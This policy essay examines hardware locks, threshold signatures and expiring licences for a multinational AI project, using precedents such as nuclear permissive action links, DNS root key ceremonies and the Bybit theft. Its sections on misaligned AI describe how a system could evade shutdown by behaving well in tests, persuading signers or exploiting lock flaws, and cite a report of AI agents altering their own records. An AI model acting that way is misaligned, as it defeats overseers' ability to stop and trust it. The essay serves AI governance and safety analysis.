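4. Make sure that nobody could use a weapon after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably be decisive against a deranged individual and would certainly deter misuse by the forces holding the weapons. But they could not fully achieve the fourth objective, the one that matters most against a hostile host. Achieving it would take further work on weapons that would destroy themselves if somebody tried to bypass the lock.

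The main design was an electromechanical switch that had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. Some bombs could not easily take this switch, so they would temporarily get a combination lock over the arming plug's socket, and soldiers would keep the plug in a self-destructing safe. Headquarters could hold the numbers and send them with an order to fire. It could also give them to the American officer beside the weapon, though Wiesner acknowledged that this would restore the level of control that existed before the locks. The full programme would cost about $23 million and finish in August 1964.

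By the 1990s the lock, called a permissive action link (PAL), was one of several layers of protection. *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a US Defense Department manual, also describes command disablement, which lets someone disable critical parts of a warhead, and active protection, which can detect tampering and disable those parts automatically. According to the manual, a PAL is meant to "delay" a deliberate unauthorised detonation while making authorised use easy.

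A lock that only delays a thief is useful if someone can act during the delay. In Europe, American custodial troops guarded the weapons, and much larger American forces were stationed nearby. They might have retaken or destroyed a stolen warhead before anyone could open the lock. The other members of an AI project hosted by the United States would have no comparable force to send, so if a lock held for a month, they could do little more than protest in that time.

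A host country that bypassed one permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, would gain only one warhead, which troops could retake. A host that stole model weights, however, could copy them and send a 2 TB model elsewhere in less than half an hour at 10 gigabits per second.

A State Department lawyer objected that locks could "not preclude seizure" of a nuclear weapon, but accepted that they would probably remove the main reason to seize one, according to a briefing book reprinted in OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*. The same would be true of a data centre whose chips and weights were useless without the members' signatures, provided the host believed it could not open the locks later.

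Sastry and colleagues cite PALs, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, as a precedent for shared control of AI. Within one chain of command, PALs require several people to cooperate, but between countries they enforced only the United States' veto. The United States designed the weapons, built the locks and chose who knew the codes, and it was far stronger than the allies it was guarding against. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would be the country the locks restrain.

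### Signing the root of the internet

The domain name system is the directory that computers use to look up internet addresses by name. Digital signatures protect its entries from forgery, and the chain of signatures leads back to one key for the root zone, the top level of the directory. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit, uses this key in a ceremony every three months.

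The root key exists in one piece, unlike the private key in a threshold signature scheme. It sits inside tamper-resistant devices called hardware security modules, which ICANN keeps in safes at a facility in El Segundo, California, with a complete replica in Culpeper, Virginia. Access to the key is divided between ICANN's staff, who run the building and the safes, and trusted representatives of the internet community, who hold the keys to safe deposit boxes that the ceremony requires.

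The DNSSEC keysigning ceremony follows a published script. According to a press account quoted in *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (Schneier, 2020), everyone present checks each step, and anyone can watch a livestream. After a few hours, the participants separate the pieces of equipment, seal them and return them to the safes. An ordinary ceremony secures the root zone for the next three months, much as a licence would authorise a training run.

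On 11 February 2020, the day before a Root Key Signing Key ceremony, staff found that one of the two safes would not open. IANA, the part of ICANN responsible for the root zone, said in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) that the fault did not endanger the key. Davies (2020) reported in *Update on Root KSK Ceremony 40* that staff had discussed the repair with the community representatives. A locksmith then spent two full working days drilling out the lock, according to The Register (2020). By 15 February the safe was open, and Davies (2020) announced in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that the ceremony would start at midnight UTC, about three days late.

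The three-day delay did little harm because the ceremonies leave time to spare. A training run whose licence expired in that time would have stopped. The repair also shows how long a government-grade safe can keep out a building owner who wants it open, although everyone had agreed to the drilling in this case.

Two months later, the pandemic kept the representatives from travelling. Murphy (2020) reported in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* that parts of the internet could fail in July if too few of them could meet. ICANN's board approved a reduced ceremony. Four representatives sent their safe deposit keys to ICANN, and its staff acted on their behalf, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020). The ceremony also covered nine months instead of three, in case the next one could not take place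 normally.

This was a sensible solution for people who trusted ICANN. In a joint AI project, it would have given the host four other members' keys and nine months of licences. Threshold signatures would have avoided the need to travel, because the holders can sign from their own capitals, but they would no longer be in the same room to watch one another work.

### Signers who could not see what they signed

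Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large part of its customers' money in a wallet that required at least three people to approve a transfer. On 21 February 2025, they approved what looked like a routine one. Thieves took more than $1.4 billion, the largest cryptocurrency theft on record according to Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The thieves did not have to steal the signers' keys or break the cryptography. They changed what the signers saw:

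1. The attackers gained control of a computer belonging to a developer at Safe, which supplied the wallet's software.
2. They used it to insert malicious code into the web page through which all the signers approved transactions.
3. The page displayed the expected transfer, but gave the signers a different transaction to sign.
4. This transaction replaced the program that enforced the wallet's rules with one written by the attackers.
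5. The new program let the attackers empty the wallet without any more approvals.

CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports that Safe and two security firms working with Bybit agreed on how the attack began. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, signed last and said shortly afterward that every signer had seen the disguised transaction.

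Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) also attributes the hack to blind signing, in which people approve data they cannot interpret. Bybit's three signers gave it little more protection than one would have, because they shared a web page and had no independent way to read the transaction. Requiring ten signers would not have helped if all ten had used the same page.

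Key holders in an AI project would also sign something they couldn't read, such as a hash of the training code. A host that supplied the software for displaying the licence could show the members a small test while having them sign for a much larger run. Each member should therefore calculate the hash on its own computer and check the chip list and the limit on operations with software written by its own staff. This would cost very little and would protect the members from a falsified display, but not from code they had read and misunderstood, especially if an AI had written it.

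The Bybit theft is another reason to use a separate key for each type of permission. The signers thought they were moving money, but their signatures could also authorize replacing the wallet's rules.

### Conditions that a running AI project lacks

The table compares the four cases with a project that trains and runs models on 100,000 chips, in servers with eight chips each.

| Case | What the lock guarded | When the holders had to act | How they could check the action | Who could respond if the lock failed |
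| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thor | 60 missiles | For a launch | An officer from each country at the controls | Two allied governments |
| PALs | Individual warheads | For use in war | An order from headquarters | American forces in Europe |
| Root zone | A key in a few devices | Four times a year | A script, witnesses and a livestream | ICANN and the outside witnesses |
| Bybit | One wallet | For each transfer | A shared web page | Nobody in time |
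| Joint AI project | Weights and about 12,500 servers | At least weekly, and constantly if each use needs approval | Code, hashes and counts of operations | Members that may be weaker than the host |

The keys in an AI project are as small as the root key, so the members could guard them in much the same way, but the machines are harder to guard. ICANN can lock its signing devices in a safe between ceremonies, and a warhead can be stored for years with its firing circuit disabled. The weights of a model in daily use, however, have to stay in working memory, on thousands of servers that the host's staff must cool, repair and replace.

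Frequent decisions also tire the people who make them. Even weekly licences would require 13 approvals in the time that the root zone normally needs one ceremony. No government would gather witnesses and read a script that often, and officials might start approving requests out of habit, as people do with routine transfers.

It is also much harder to see what the machines in a data centre are doing. During the Cuban missile crisis, Britain considered offering to immobilise the Thors in return for a similar halt in Cuba. According to Twigge and Scott, British experts thought both sides could take the missiles off their launch ramps, so inspectors would only need to look at the ramps. Data centre inspectors would have no such simple check unless the machines were switched off, because training and everyday use are so hard to tell apart.

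The lack of outside force depends partly on where the members choose to put the machines. If the host were a small country that relied on the other members for its defence, it would take their threats more seriously, and a lock that only delayed it would be more useful. The United States is unlikely to accept this arrangement for most of the project's computing power, and the arrangement would not help once the weights had been copied abroad.

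Some of the project's decisions resemble a root-zone ceremony. Creating the keys, replacing a key holder and releasing readable weights should all be rare, and each can be delayed by a few days if necessary. The members could meet for these, bring their own equipment and check every step together. They could approve the start of a large run in the same way if they understood the code. Daily use of the model would still depend on chips that work unattended in the host's building.

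## How could a member or a misaligned AI get around the veto?

A member that wants a powerful AI of its own could get one without breaking the project's locks, by keeping a copy of the model, winning over other key holders, or training a new model on chips that have no locks. The veto's value against such a member depends mainly on how long these routes take. A misaligned AI poses a different problem because it may be running with every member's approval, and the members may rely on it when deciding whether to let it continue.

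### Keeping a copy

A member's fastest route is to keep a readable copy of the model after the members have lawfully decrypted it, because this requires no training run. The member could also adapt the copy quickly, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation of the original training, according to Ansari. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 1% would take about a week on 20,000 H100s.

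Sealed processors and models divided among sites narrow this route without closing it, and neither can recall a copy that has already left.

The number of chips a cheating member has to compromise depends on its goal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that breaking the rules on AI development would require compromising many chips. A few would be enough for some forbidden fine-tuning, and extracting a model might take only one.

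Factory checks give limited protection against a member who alters a single chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of finished devices, for example one in a thousand. That sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of 1,000 altered chips, but only a 0.1% chance of including a single altered chip. They also propose assigning chips to buyers at random, so that a saboteur can't predict where an altered chip will go. But if half the project's chips go to the host, a single altered chip has an even chance of going there.

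A member could also copy much of the model's ability without having its weights, by training a smaller model on its answers, which is called distillation. Ansari cites a scenario in which a developer trains a "teacher model" above a legal limit, never releases it, and sells a smaller model distilled from it. Any member with daily access to the project's model could use it as a teacher. Limiting how many answers each member gets would slow this down, but it would also restrict the use that members joined the project for.

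### Winning over key holders

A host could get around the veto without breaking the hardware by bribing or threatening key holders, or by waiting for friendlier governments to take office. A chip can check that a signature is valid, but not why the holder gave it, so it would unlock if enough holders signed.

A higher threshold makes it harder to win over enough key holders, and so does choosing enough of them from outside the host's alliance. A government could also use Shamir's method to split its own key share among, say, its parliament, a court and its security service, since a share is itself only a number. A briber would then have to win over several institutions in each country.

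None of this helps much if a key-holding government falls to a coup, because the new leaders would inherit the key. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the AI systems that companies use internally, warns that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without the many conspirators a coup normally needs. The group could include people with privileged or unauthorised access and the AI itself. If using the project's AI required signatures from six governments, anyone who wanted to use it to seize power would again need conspirators. The other members could also replace a captured key holder if enough of them remained to meet the threshold.

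### Training on chips without locks

The project's locks cover only its own chips. Aarne and Petrie point out that when locked chips first appear, almost all the world's existing computing power will have no such locks. A member could use chips its companies already own, stockpile more, or secretly manufacture new ones.

The time needed to train a replacement model is simple arithmetic:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

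Training a model that requires 5 × 10²⁶ operations, almost eight times the research organisation Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, would take about 723 days on 20,000 unlicensed H100s, or about 72 days on 200,000. This assumes that each H100 works at about 40% of its peak speed, performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

These figures leave out the time needed to gather the chips, prepare the data, recover from failures and fine-tune the result. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the price of an H100 at $25,000, or about $50,000 including its share of servers and networking. The smaller cluster would cost about $1 billion and the larger one about $10 billion, which would be a minor obstacle for a state. American companies already own far more than 200,000 chips of this class, so a US government that could commandeer them would be closer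 to the 72-day case.

Closing this route would require extending the locks well beyond the project. Aarne and Petrie suggest that FlexHEGs, alongside registries of chips, factories and data centres, could help verify that nobody is developing frontier AI outside a shared project. In Forethought's plan, extending the locks would mean asking American cloud companies to accept the same controls as the joint project.

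### Know-how and better algorithms

Working on the project would also teach members how to train a similar model without it. Their engineers would know which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed, and no cryptographic or hardware control can stop them from taking that knowledge home. The members could restrict access to the training code, but key holders need to examine the code before they sign for a run, and checking it more carefully means more people learn how to repeat the run.

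Better algorithms also shorten the delay. In a 2026 model, Rahman assumes that the computation needed for a given level of ability currently falls by a factor of three each year, a figure from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. Rahman assumes that improvement would slow to 50% a year if governments severely restricted AI development. The table applies both rates to the example, assuming the member uses the methods available when it starts training.

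| Start of the unlicensed run | 20,000 chips | 200,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Now | 723 days | 72 days |
| In one year, with threefold yearly improvement | 241 days | 24 days |
| In two years, with threefold yearly improvement | 80 days | 8 days |
| In one year, with 50% yearly improvement | 482 days | 48 days |
| In two years, with 50% yearly improvement | 321 days | 32 days |

If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a member with 20,000 chips would finish sooner by delaying its run. After a 258-day wait, its methods would be about 2.2 times as efficient and the run would take 332 days, so it would finish after 590 days instead of 723. A member with 200,000 chips would not finish sooner by waiting.

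The project's own models would presumably improve in the meantime, so the member would catch up only with the model it had left behind. That may be enough if the old model was already dangerous. The member could also save time by starting from a published model, or make up for a weaker model by using more computation on each answer. Ansari lists this last method among the ways around limits on training.

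The members would therefore need to update any estimate of the delay regularly. They could adapt a method that Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest for adjusting limits on training. Regulators would lower the limit accordingly whenever a model reached a given level on a broad set of tests with less computation than the previous best.

### Training across scattered sites

A member that wanted to hide an unlicensed run could spread it over many small sites. Normally, the chips in a training run exchange data constantly over very fast connections. With the DiLoCo family of methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before combining its changes with those from the other sites. The sites can also compress the changes heavily before sending them.

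Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated this under harsh conditions. Each site was limited to the computing power of 16 H100s, the sites communicated over an ordinary 100-megabit internet connection, and training could take about two years. The last column shows how much ordinary training in one place would be needed to produce an equally good model.

| Target, in operations | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent ordinary training |
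| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Scattering works well for small runs and badly for large ones, partly because a small site doesn't have enough memory for a large model. The developer therefore has to train a smaller model on far more data than is efficient. The 4,706 sites in the last row contain about 75,000 H100s, which could do the equivalent training in about eight days if they were in one data centre.

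A host state could instead use medium-sized data centres on its own territory and lay private cables between them. In Rahman's simulation, a connection ten times as fast cuts the cost of the 10²⁵ run from $31 million to $13 million. Rahman also cites a study by Sevilla and Troynikov (2025) of 23 large data centres working as one over 4,800 km of optical fibre. Such a network might look like an ordinary cloud business from outside.

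DiLoCo has not been tested on the largest training runs. The biggest published run, Covenant-72B, used less than a thousandth of the computation in the 5 × 10²⁶-operation example, and Rahman estimated the main losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model.

A member with few chips of its own could rent them from several cloud companies, so that no company saw a run large enough to report. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this "compute structuring" and says it would be hard to detect unless the companies shared information. Communication patterns may not reveal it either, since the developers of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronised their sites only once every 38 minutes.

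Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic or limiting connection speeds. Chip registries look more promising because a scattered run needs more chips than a centralised one. Whistleblower programmes, inspections and intelligence work also become more effective the longer a run lasts. These measures would help detect a run, but the project's signatures could stop one only if the chips at the hidden sites had locks too.

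### Could the other members respond in time?

The other members would first have to notice that the veto was being bypassed. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines which AI agreements states could verify, assuming, pessimistically, that scattered training works with little loss and algorithms improve quickly. It concludes that states can already verify agreements to pool resources, because a shared institution gives its members information about what it does. States can't yet verify rules about what data centres may compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. For some years, then, members who knew a great deal about the project might still know little about what its host was training elsewhere.

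If the governments discovered the 20,000-chip run after six months, they would have about a year and a half left, enough time to impose sanctions and cut off the host's supply of new chips and chipmaking equipment. If they discovered the 200,000-chip run halfway through, they would have five weeks left. An embargo would not affect chips already installed, and the governments could easily spend that time arguing about the evidence.

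To respond within weeks, the other members would have to use things they already controlled. They could stop signing licences for the project's chips in the host country and continue the work elsewhere. Forethought's plan would let any six of the other founders carry on without the United States. If they had an encrypted copy of the latest saved model abroad, they could resume from it while the United States started from scratch. That prospect might deter a breach more than the lock does, though it would also turn a joint project into a race.

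This works only if the others can reach the threshold without the host. If every licence needed all nine signatures, the host could break the agreement and still keep everybody else's chips switched off. Aarne and Petrie similarly conclude that, between rival states, an agreement that relies on checking compliance may be more stable than one that relies on locks, because a state can abandon it as soon as it detects cheating. With locks, it might first have to find a way to unlock its own chips.

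### When the AI is the adversary

No member gains from losing control of the AI, so even a host that would resist the others in a power struggle would probably help them stop a misaligned system. But all nine governments could still vote for a project that creates one by mistake. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that a US national project racing towards superhuman AI would have a significant chance of accidentally creating misaligned AIs capable of disempowering humanity, and recommends some form of halt or "off switch" instead.

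The right to stop the AI is therefore more useful here than a say in decisions. To keep running after its licence lapsed, an AI would have to obtain enough key shares, find a flaw in the lock, or persuade people to sign.

An expiring licence does not affect a copy of the AI running on unlocked chips. Such a copy needs no retraining, so the delays calculated above give no protection against it. The licence also helps only if the members recognise the danger and refuse to renew. A power grab by the host would probably become obvious at some point, for example when foreign inspectors have to leave, but a misaligned AI could behave well in every test for as long as its continued operation depended on the results.

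### Signers who rely on the AI

Key holders would have to read code, interpret test results and take advice, and AI is already involved in all three. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they are merged, and another Claude model judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. Anthropic estimates that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. But the company also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes.

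An official asked to approve a week of training could be looking at code written by the AI, checked by a related AI and summarised by a third. Nine signatures would add little if all nine holders relied on the same system, as Bybit's signers all relied on one web page. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the company Hugging Face. It reports that agents that should have had no contact with one another coordinated and altered parts of some of their own records, and that the investigators had to rely on "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse the data.

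To reduce this dependence, the members could keep the lock small enough for people to check line by line. Petrie's security blocks, at about 40,000 transistors each, might be small enough, but the software for a large training run would not be. Each member could also run its own tests, using its own staff and AI models from different developers. Older and less capable models might be easier to trust, but they might also miss more flaws.

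Aarne and Petrie suggest redundancy for rival blocs that could also help here. Two guarantee processors, each designed and made by a different bloc, would check every output, and the device would lock if they disagreed. They think this might raise the overhead from 5% to 10%. The design should defeat a back door planted by one bloc, but it would help much less against a misaligned AI that both blocs had used to design their processors.

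All of this takes time, and a project racing rivals would be tempted to accept the AI's summary. The members could agree in advance that nobody signs a renewal without some evidence produced independently of the AI. As models become more capable, that evidence will be harder to obtain.

### One design against both dangers?

The two dangers need different rules. To prevent a power grab, the project should require many signatures for anything that increases what the host can do. To contain a misaligned AI, people need to be able to stop the machines quickly and repair whatever the AI is exploiting.

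Suppose engineers discover a flaw in the guarantee processors' firmware that an AI could use to escape. If eight of nine members must sign any firmware change, the fix may take days while each government examines it. Letting two members approve urgent fixes would be faster, but a chip can't tell a real fix from a back door presented as one, so a host with one ally could use the emergency procedure to remove the lock.

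The members could get around this by letting a few of them halt the machines immediately, then putting the fix through the normal approval process while the machines were off. The pause would be tolerable for a training run, but if hospitals or power grids depended on the model, it might be as dangerous as the flaw.

If any one member could order a halt, a government that noticed something wrong could stop the project without first convincing the others. But a member could also threaten to stop the project unless it got a larger share of the profits, and an outsider could halt it by compromising any one of the nine holders.

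A time limit on each stop would weaken the threat. Each member might be allowed one three-day stop per three-month run, after which work would resume unless enough members refused to renew the licence. In the worst case, nine separate stops would delay a run by 27 days. A stop would give a worried member time to show the others what it had found, but a misaligned AI could outlast it by leaving no convincing evidence.

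The case for one combined system is that guarding against either danger requires much of the same equipment: chips that stop without a valid licence, keys held in several countries and reliable records of what the machines are doing. Both dangers may also arise at once. *AI Behind Closed Doors* considers coups in which insiders and an AI act together, and a system designed for only one danger could miss the other.

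The argument against such a lock is that it can obstruct the people trying to contain an AI. Chips that keep the weights from the host must also keep them from the host's engineers, who may need to examine the model urgently if it starts to misbehave. Each added emergency rule also gives a hostile member or an AI something else to exploit. And a cooperative host could respond to a misaligned AI by cutting the power, which requires no cryptography.

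The members should probably use the same chips and key holders against both a rogue member and a misaligned AI, but keep the permissions separate so that a short halt needs only one or two signatures. Every data centre should also have a manual power cut-off that works without the network or any software the AI has written. The engineers' access to the weights is harder to settle. A sealed room where staff from several members could examine the model together would help, but it would still be on the host's territory.

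## What new risks and objections do hardware locks bring?

If a lock stops AI chips when their licence runs out, an enemy could shut down a data centre without entering it by destroying enough key shares. A fault in the lock could also shut it down by accident. Nvidia and China's internet regulator have both objected to remote off-switches on AI chips, although nobody has yet built the kind a joint project would need.

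### The lock as a target

Petrie proposes defences against most of these dangers, and Aarne and Petrie add tests of finished devices.

| Danger | Effect | Proposed defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thieves steal enough key shares | They can license any chip that accepts the key | Several independent signers; certified hardware security modules; different keys for different batches of chips |
| Somebody destroys the keys | Chips stop for good once their licences run out | Encrypted backups in different places |
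| The connection to the key holders fails | Chips stop until it returns | Licences that last for days; satellite links; storage devices carried by hand |
| All the chips share a hidden flaw | One discovery could unlock or disable all of them | Several lock designs on each chip; detailed imaging of sampled chips |
| A tamper sensor gives a false alarm | The chip disables itself | Extensive testing of sampled devices |

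Losing the keys to 100,000 chips would waste $2.5 billion of hardware at Rahman's price for an H100. Under a 6-of-9 threshold, an enemy could cause that loss by destroying only four shares and their backups, which might be easier than attacking a guarded data centre.

A threshold makes backups worth the added risk of theft. Suppose each copy of a share has a 10% chance of being destroyed and a 1% chance of being stolen each year. With one copy per holder, the chance of losing four or more of the nine shares is about 0.8%, and the chance that thieves get six is about one in 12 billion. With three copies per holder, the chance of losing four or more falls to about one in 8 billion, while the chance that thieves get six rises only to about one in 19 million. These figures assume independent losses, so they understate the risk from a war or from a fault in a device that all the holders use. Separate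 keys for each batch of chips have a similar weakness, because a thief who opens one safe may find a holder's shares of all of them.

Longer licences help if a saboteur cuts the network cable, but not if the power also fails. Petrie's security blocks lose their allowance when the chip powers off, so a saboteur who cut the connection and got past the backup power supply could stop the whole cluster until key holders signed new licences. Petrie also describes blocks that keep track of licence numbers in permanent memory. Because the next numbers are predictable, key holders could sign a few emergency licences for these blocks in advance, but the host could also use those licences to keep working after the key holders refuse to sign more.

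Putting several lock designs on each chip makes the chip harder to unlock, because an attacker has to defeat blocks of every design. But it may also make the chip easier to sabotage, because a fault in any part can spoil the whole calculation, so a saboteur needs a flaw in only one design. Petrie accepts that flawed blocks could stop legitimate work, and expects the methods chip designers already use for other components to reduce the risk. Even if only one block in a million failed each year, a chip with 10,000 blocks would have a 1% chance of failing that year, and a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 of them.

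The harm from a false tamper alarm depends on how the chip responds. Petrie suggests circuits that detect voltage disturbances and reset a block's allowance, so a false alarm would only mean issuing a new licence. A sealed FlexHEG enclosure might instead blow fuses and destroy the chip. If one enclosure in 1,000 did this by mistake each year, the project would lose 100 chips worth $2.5 million, which it could afford. A cooling failure or an earthquake that set off thousands of sensors at once would be much worse.

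Ansari describes fuse-blowing as an optional addition to wiping the chip's secrets. If the chip only wiped its secrets, the members could inspect it and return it to service, though they might miss an intruder's changes. Aarne and Petrie want testers to confirm that the self-disabling mechanism works when somebody tampers with it. Testers would also need to confirm that ordinary heat, vibration and power cuts don't set it off.

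### When only one side is free

A flaw in the lock is especially dangerous if only one state knows about it. That state could keep signing new rules while it prepared to free its own chips. It could then refuse to sign any further changes, leaving the others bound by the old rules. Aarne and Petrie warn that this could concentrate power in one state and push the others into drastic, destabilising action. They think the mere possibility could make binding rules unacceptable to many important states.

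The size of the state's lead depends on the kind of flaw. If the state has to open each chip by hand, progress will be slow and others may notice. A software or firmware flaw could let it unlock a very large number of chips almost at once.

Suppose the United States found such a flaw in Forethought's project and freed its half of the chips. If licences needed six of nine signatures, the other founders could keep their own half running as long as no more than two of them sided with the United States. But their chips would still enforce the old limits on training, and if changing the rules took eight signatures, the United States and one ally could stop the others from lifting those limits.

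The members could agree that any six of them may lift the limits after someone proves a breach. But a chip can't assess that proof, so six members could use the same procedure to abandon the agreement for any other reason.

### Checking compliance without enforcing it

Aarne and Petrie compare such rules with an agreement based only on verification, in which chips can prove what they have computed but the hardware doesn't block violations. Under verification alone, a state that catches its rival cheating can drop its own restrictions the same day, so the rival gains less by cheating first.

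By their test, a state gains from breaking an agreement when W × (1 − p) × q > 1, where W is the value of winning the race, p is the chance of catastrophe, and q is the first defector's chance of winning. With the earlier values of 1.5 for W and 10% for p, breaking the agreement is worth 0.74 if quick detection holds q at 55%, so the state does better by keeping it. If locks hold the rival back and q rises to 85%, breaking it is worth 1.15, so the state gains from defecting. Both values of q are illustrative, since nobody knows how large the lead would be.

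An agreement without locks can also collapse faster. Both sides would have large numbers of unrestricted chips and could immediately switch to the methods they had banned. Aarne and Petrie point out that this might make a catastrophe more likely, but that fear of one could discourage both sides from breaking the agreement. If p were 40%, breaking it would be worth only 0.77 even with q at 85%.

Aarne and Petrie think locks would be more stable if a brief violation could cause a catastrophe or give one side a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. If chips reported almost immediately, such a violation might have to succeed within hours, which they considered implausible in April 2025.

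Theft of the weights is different, because retaliation would not recover a stolen copy. Verification also works better between two blocs with their own data centres than in a project where the host has all the machines, because the other members would have nowhere to resume work. Both are reasons to keep the strongest locks on decryption. A joint project could rely more on verification to govern training if members other than the host had enough chips of their own to respond.

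The two approaches can also work together. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if a government claims to have lost chips that it may have hidden, refusing licences to those chips could restore confidence without restricting the rest.

### Nvidia, China and the Chip Security Act

The political dispute so far has been about smuggling, not joint projects. In May 2025, American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to stop buyers diverting advanced AI chips to China. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it was selling in China. In a statement quoted by TRT World, the regulator cited the lawmakers' demand for tracking and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had mature technology for tracking and remote shutdown.

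China's cyberspace regulator asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control, Fortune (2025) reported. By 12 August, Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Security may not have been their only reason, since China also wants to depend less on foreign chips.

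In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published that August, Nvidia argues that a built-in kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to read the encrypted data. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip.

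Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips abroad, but its security argument deserves an answer. The argument is most convincing against a secret switch controlled by one company or government. It is weaker against a joint project's lock, because the members would know about it, agree to it and share the keys. Nvidia's complaint about a "permanent flaw beyond user control" is harder to answer, because a lock the host could remove would be useless to the other members.

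The Chip Security Act would require much less than a kill switch. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42 to 0 in March 2026 did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea (2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition in that version that counts periodic audits at the buyer's site as a security mechanism. Rehman objects that unless inspections come at random or at very short notice, the buyer can move evidence before the auditors arrive. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

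The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

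A bill in the US Congress would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that in early December 2026 the bill had cleared its last obstacle to inclusion in the annual defence bill but was not yet law. That week, Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use software that can report the chips' locations for US government audits.

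### Location checks and off-switches

A location check shows where a chip is but, unlike an off-switch, doesn't let anyone stop it. The check can work by timing how long the chip takes to sign a random number from a server and send it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 km away, since the signal has to travel there and back. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers could be set up and maintained for several years for under $1 million.

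| Control | What it lets another party do | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection or inventory count | Find out whether chips are missing | Allowed by the Chip Security Act |
| Location signal | Find out roughly where a chip is | Allowed by the Act; Nvidia is introducing location software |
| Region lock | Stop chips that can't prove they are near an approved server | Proposed |
| Expiring licence | Stop chips by withholding signatures | Proposed for AI chips |

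A location check could become an off-switch with just one more rule, which stops the chip if the check fails, as in a region lock. A firmware update could add that rule, so even a buyer that trusts the manufacturer's current firmware has reason to worry about the next update.

The Act would make little difference to a joint project hosted by the United States. It covers chips sent abroad, and the other members would already know where the host's chips were. They would need to know what the chips were doing and be able to stop them.

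### Open designs and chip inspections

Supporters of hardware locks would publish the design to address fears of hidden backdoors. Aarne and Petrie point to OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for security hardware, and to seL4, an open-source operating system kernel. These projects have limited resources, but governments could fund them. Commercial designs usually have to withstand less determined attackers, and companies often cut security testing short to release chips sooner.

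An expert can miss a subtle flaw even in a public design. Some people suspect that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rival states design the lock together and make one another justify each choice. This matters most for the sealed enclosure, since engineers can't check physical defences as rigorously as software or a chip's logic.

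If states can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could design the enclosure around the other's chips. In Forethought's project, Japan and the Netherlands might design the enclosures for machines in the United States, since both countries would want the enclosures to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie would not let one bloc design the other's guarantee processor, because the designer could hide a flaw in the licensing system and exploit it to restrict the other bloc's chips.

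The members would also have to check that the factory built the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie propose observers from each major bloc, factory equipment that cannot make a different chip without their permission, and independent testing of every guarantee processor. Inspectors would take apart and image a small sample of the finished devices, and outside security researchers would receive other devices to attack.

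Sampling one in 1,000 of 100,000 chips would use up 100 chips, worth about $2.5 million at the H100's price. Ansari considers a backdoor in a whole production run the more serious threat from states. Sampling could work well against this, because every chip in the sample would contain the backdoor. It would work badly if only a few chips were altered, and it would not reveal a flaw in the agreed design.

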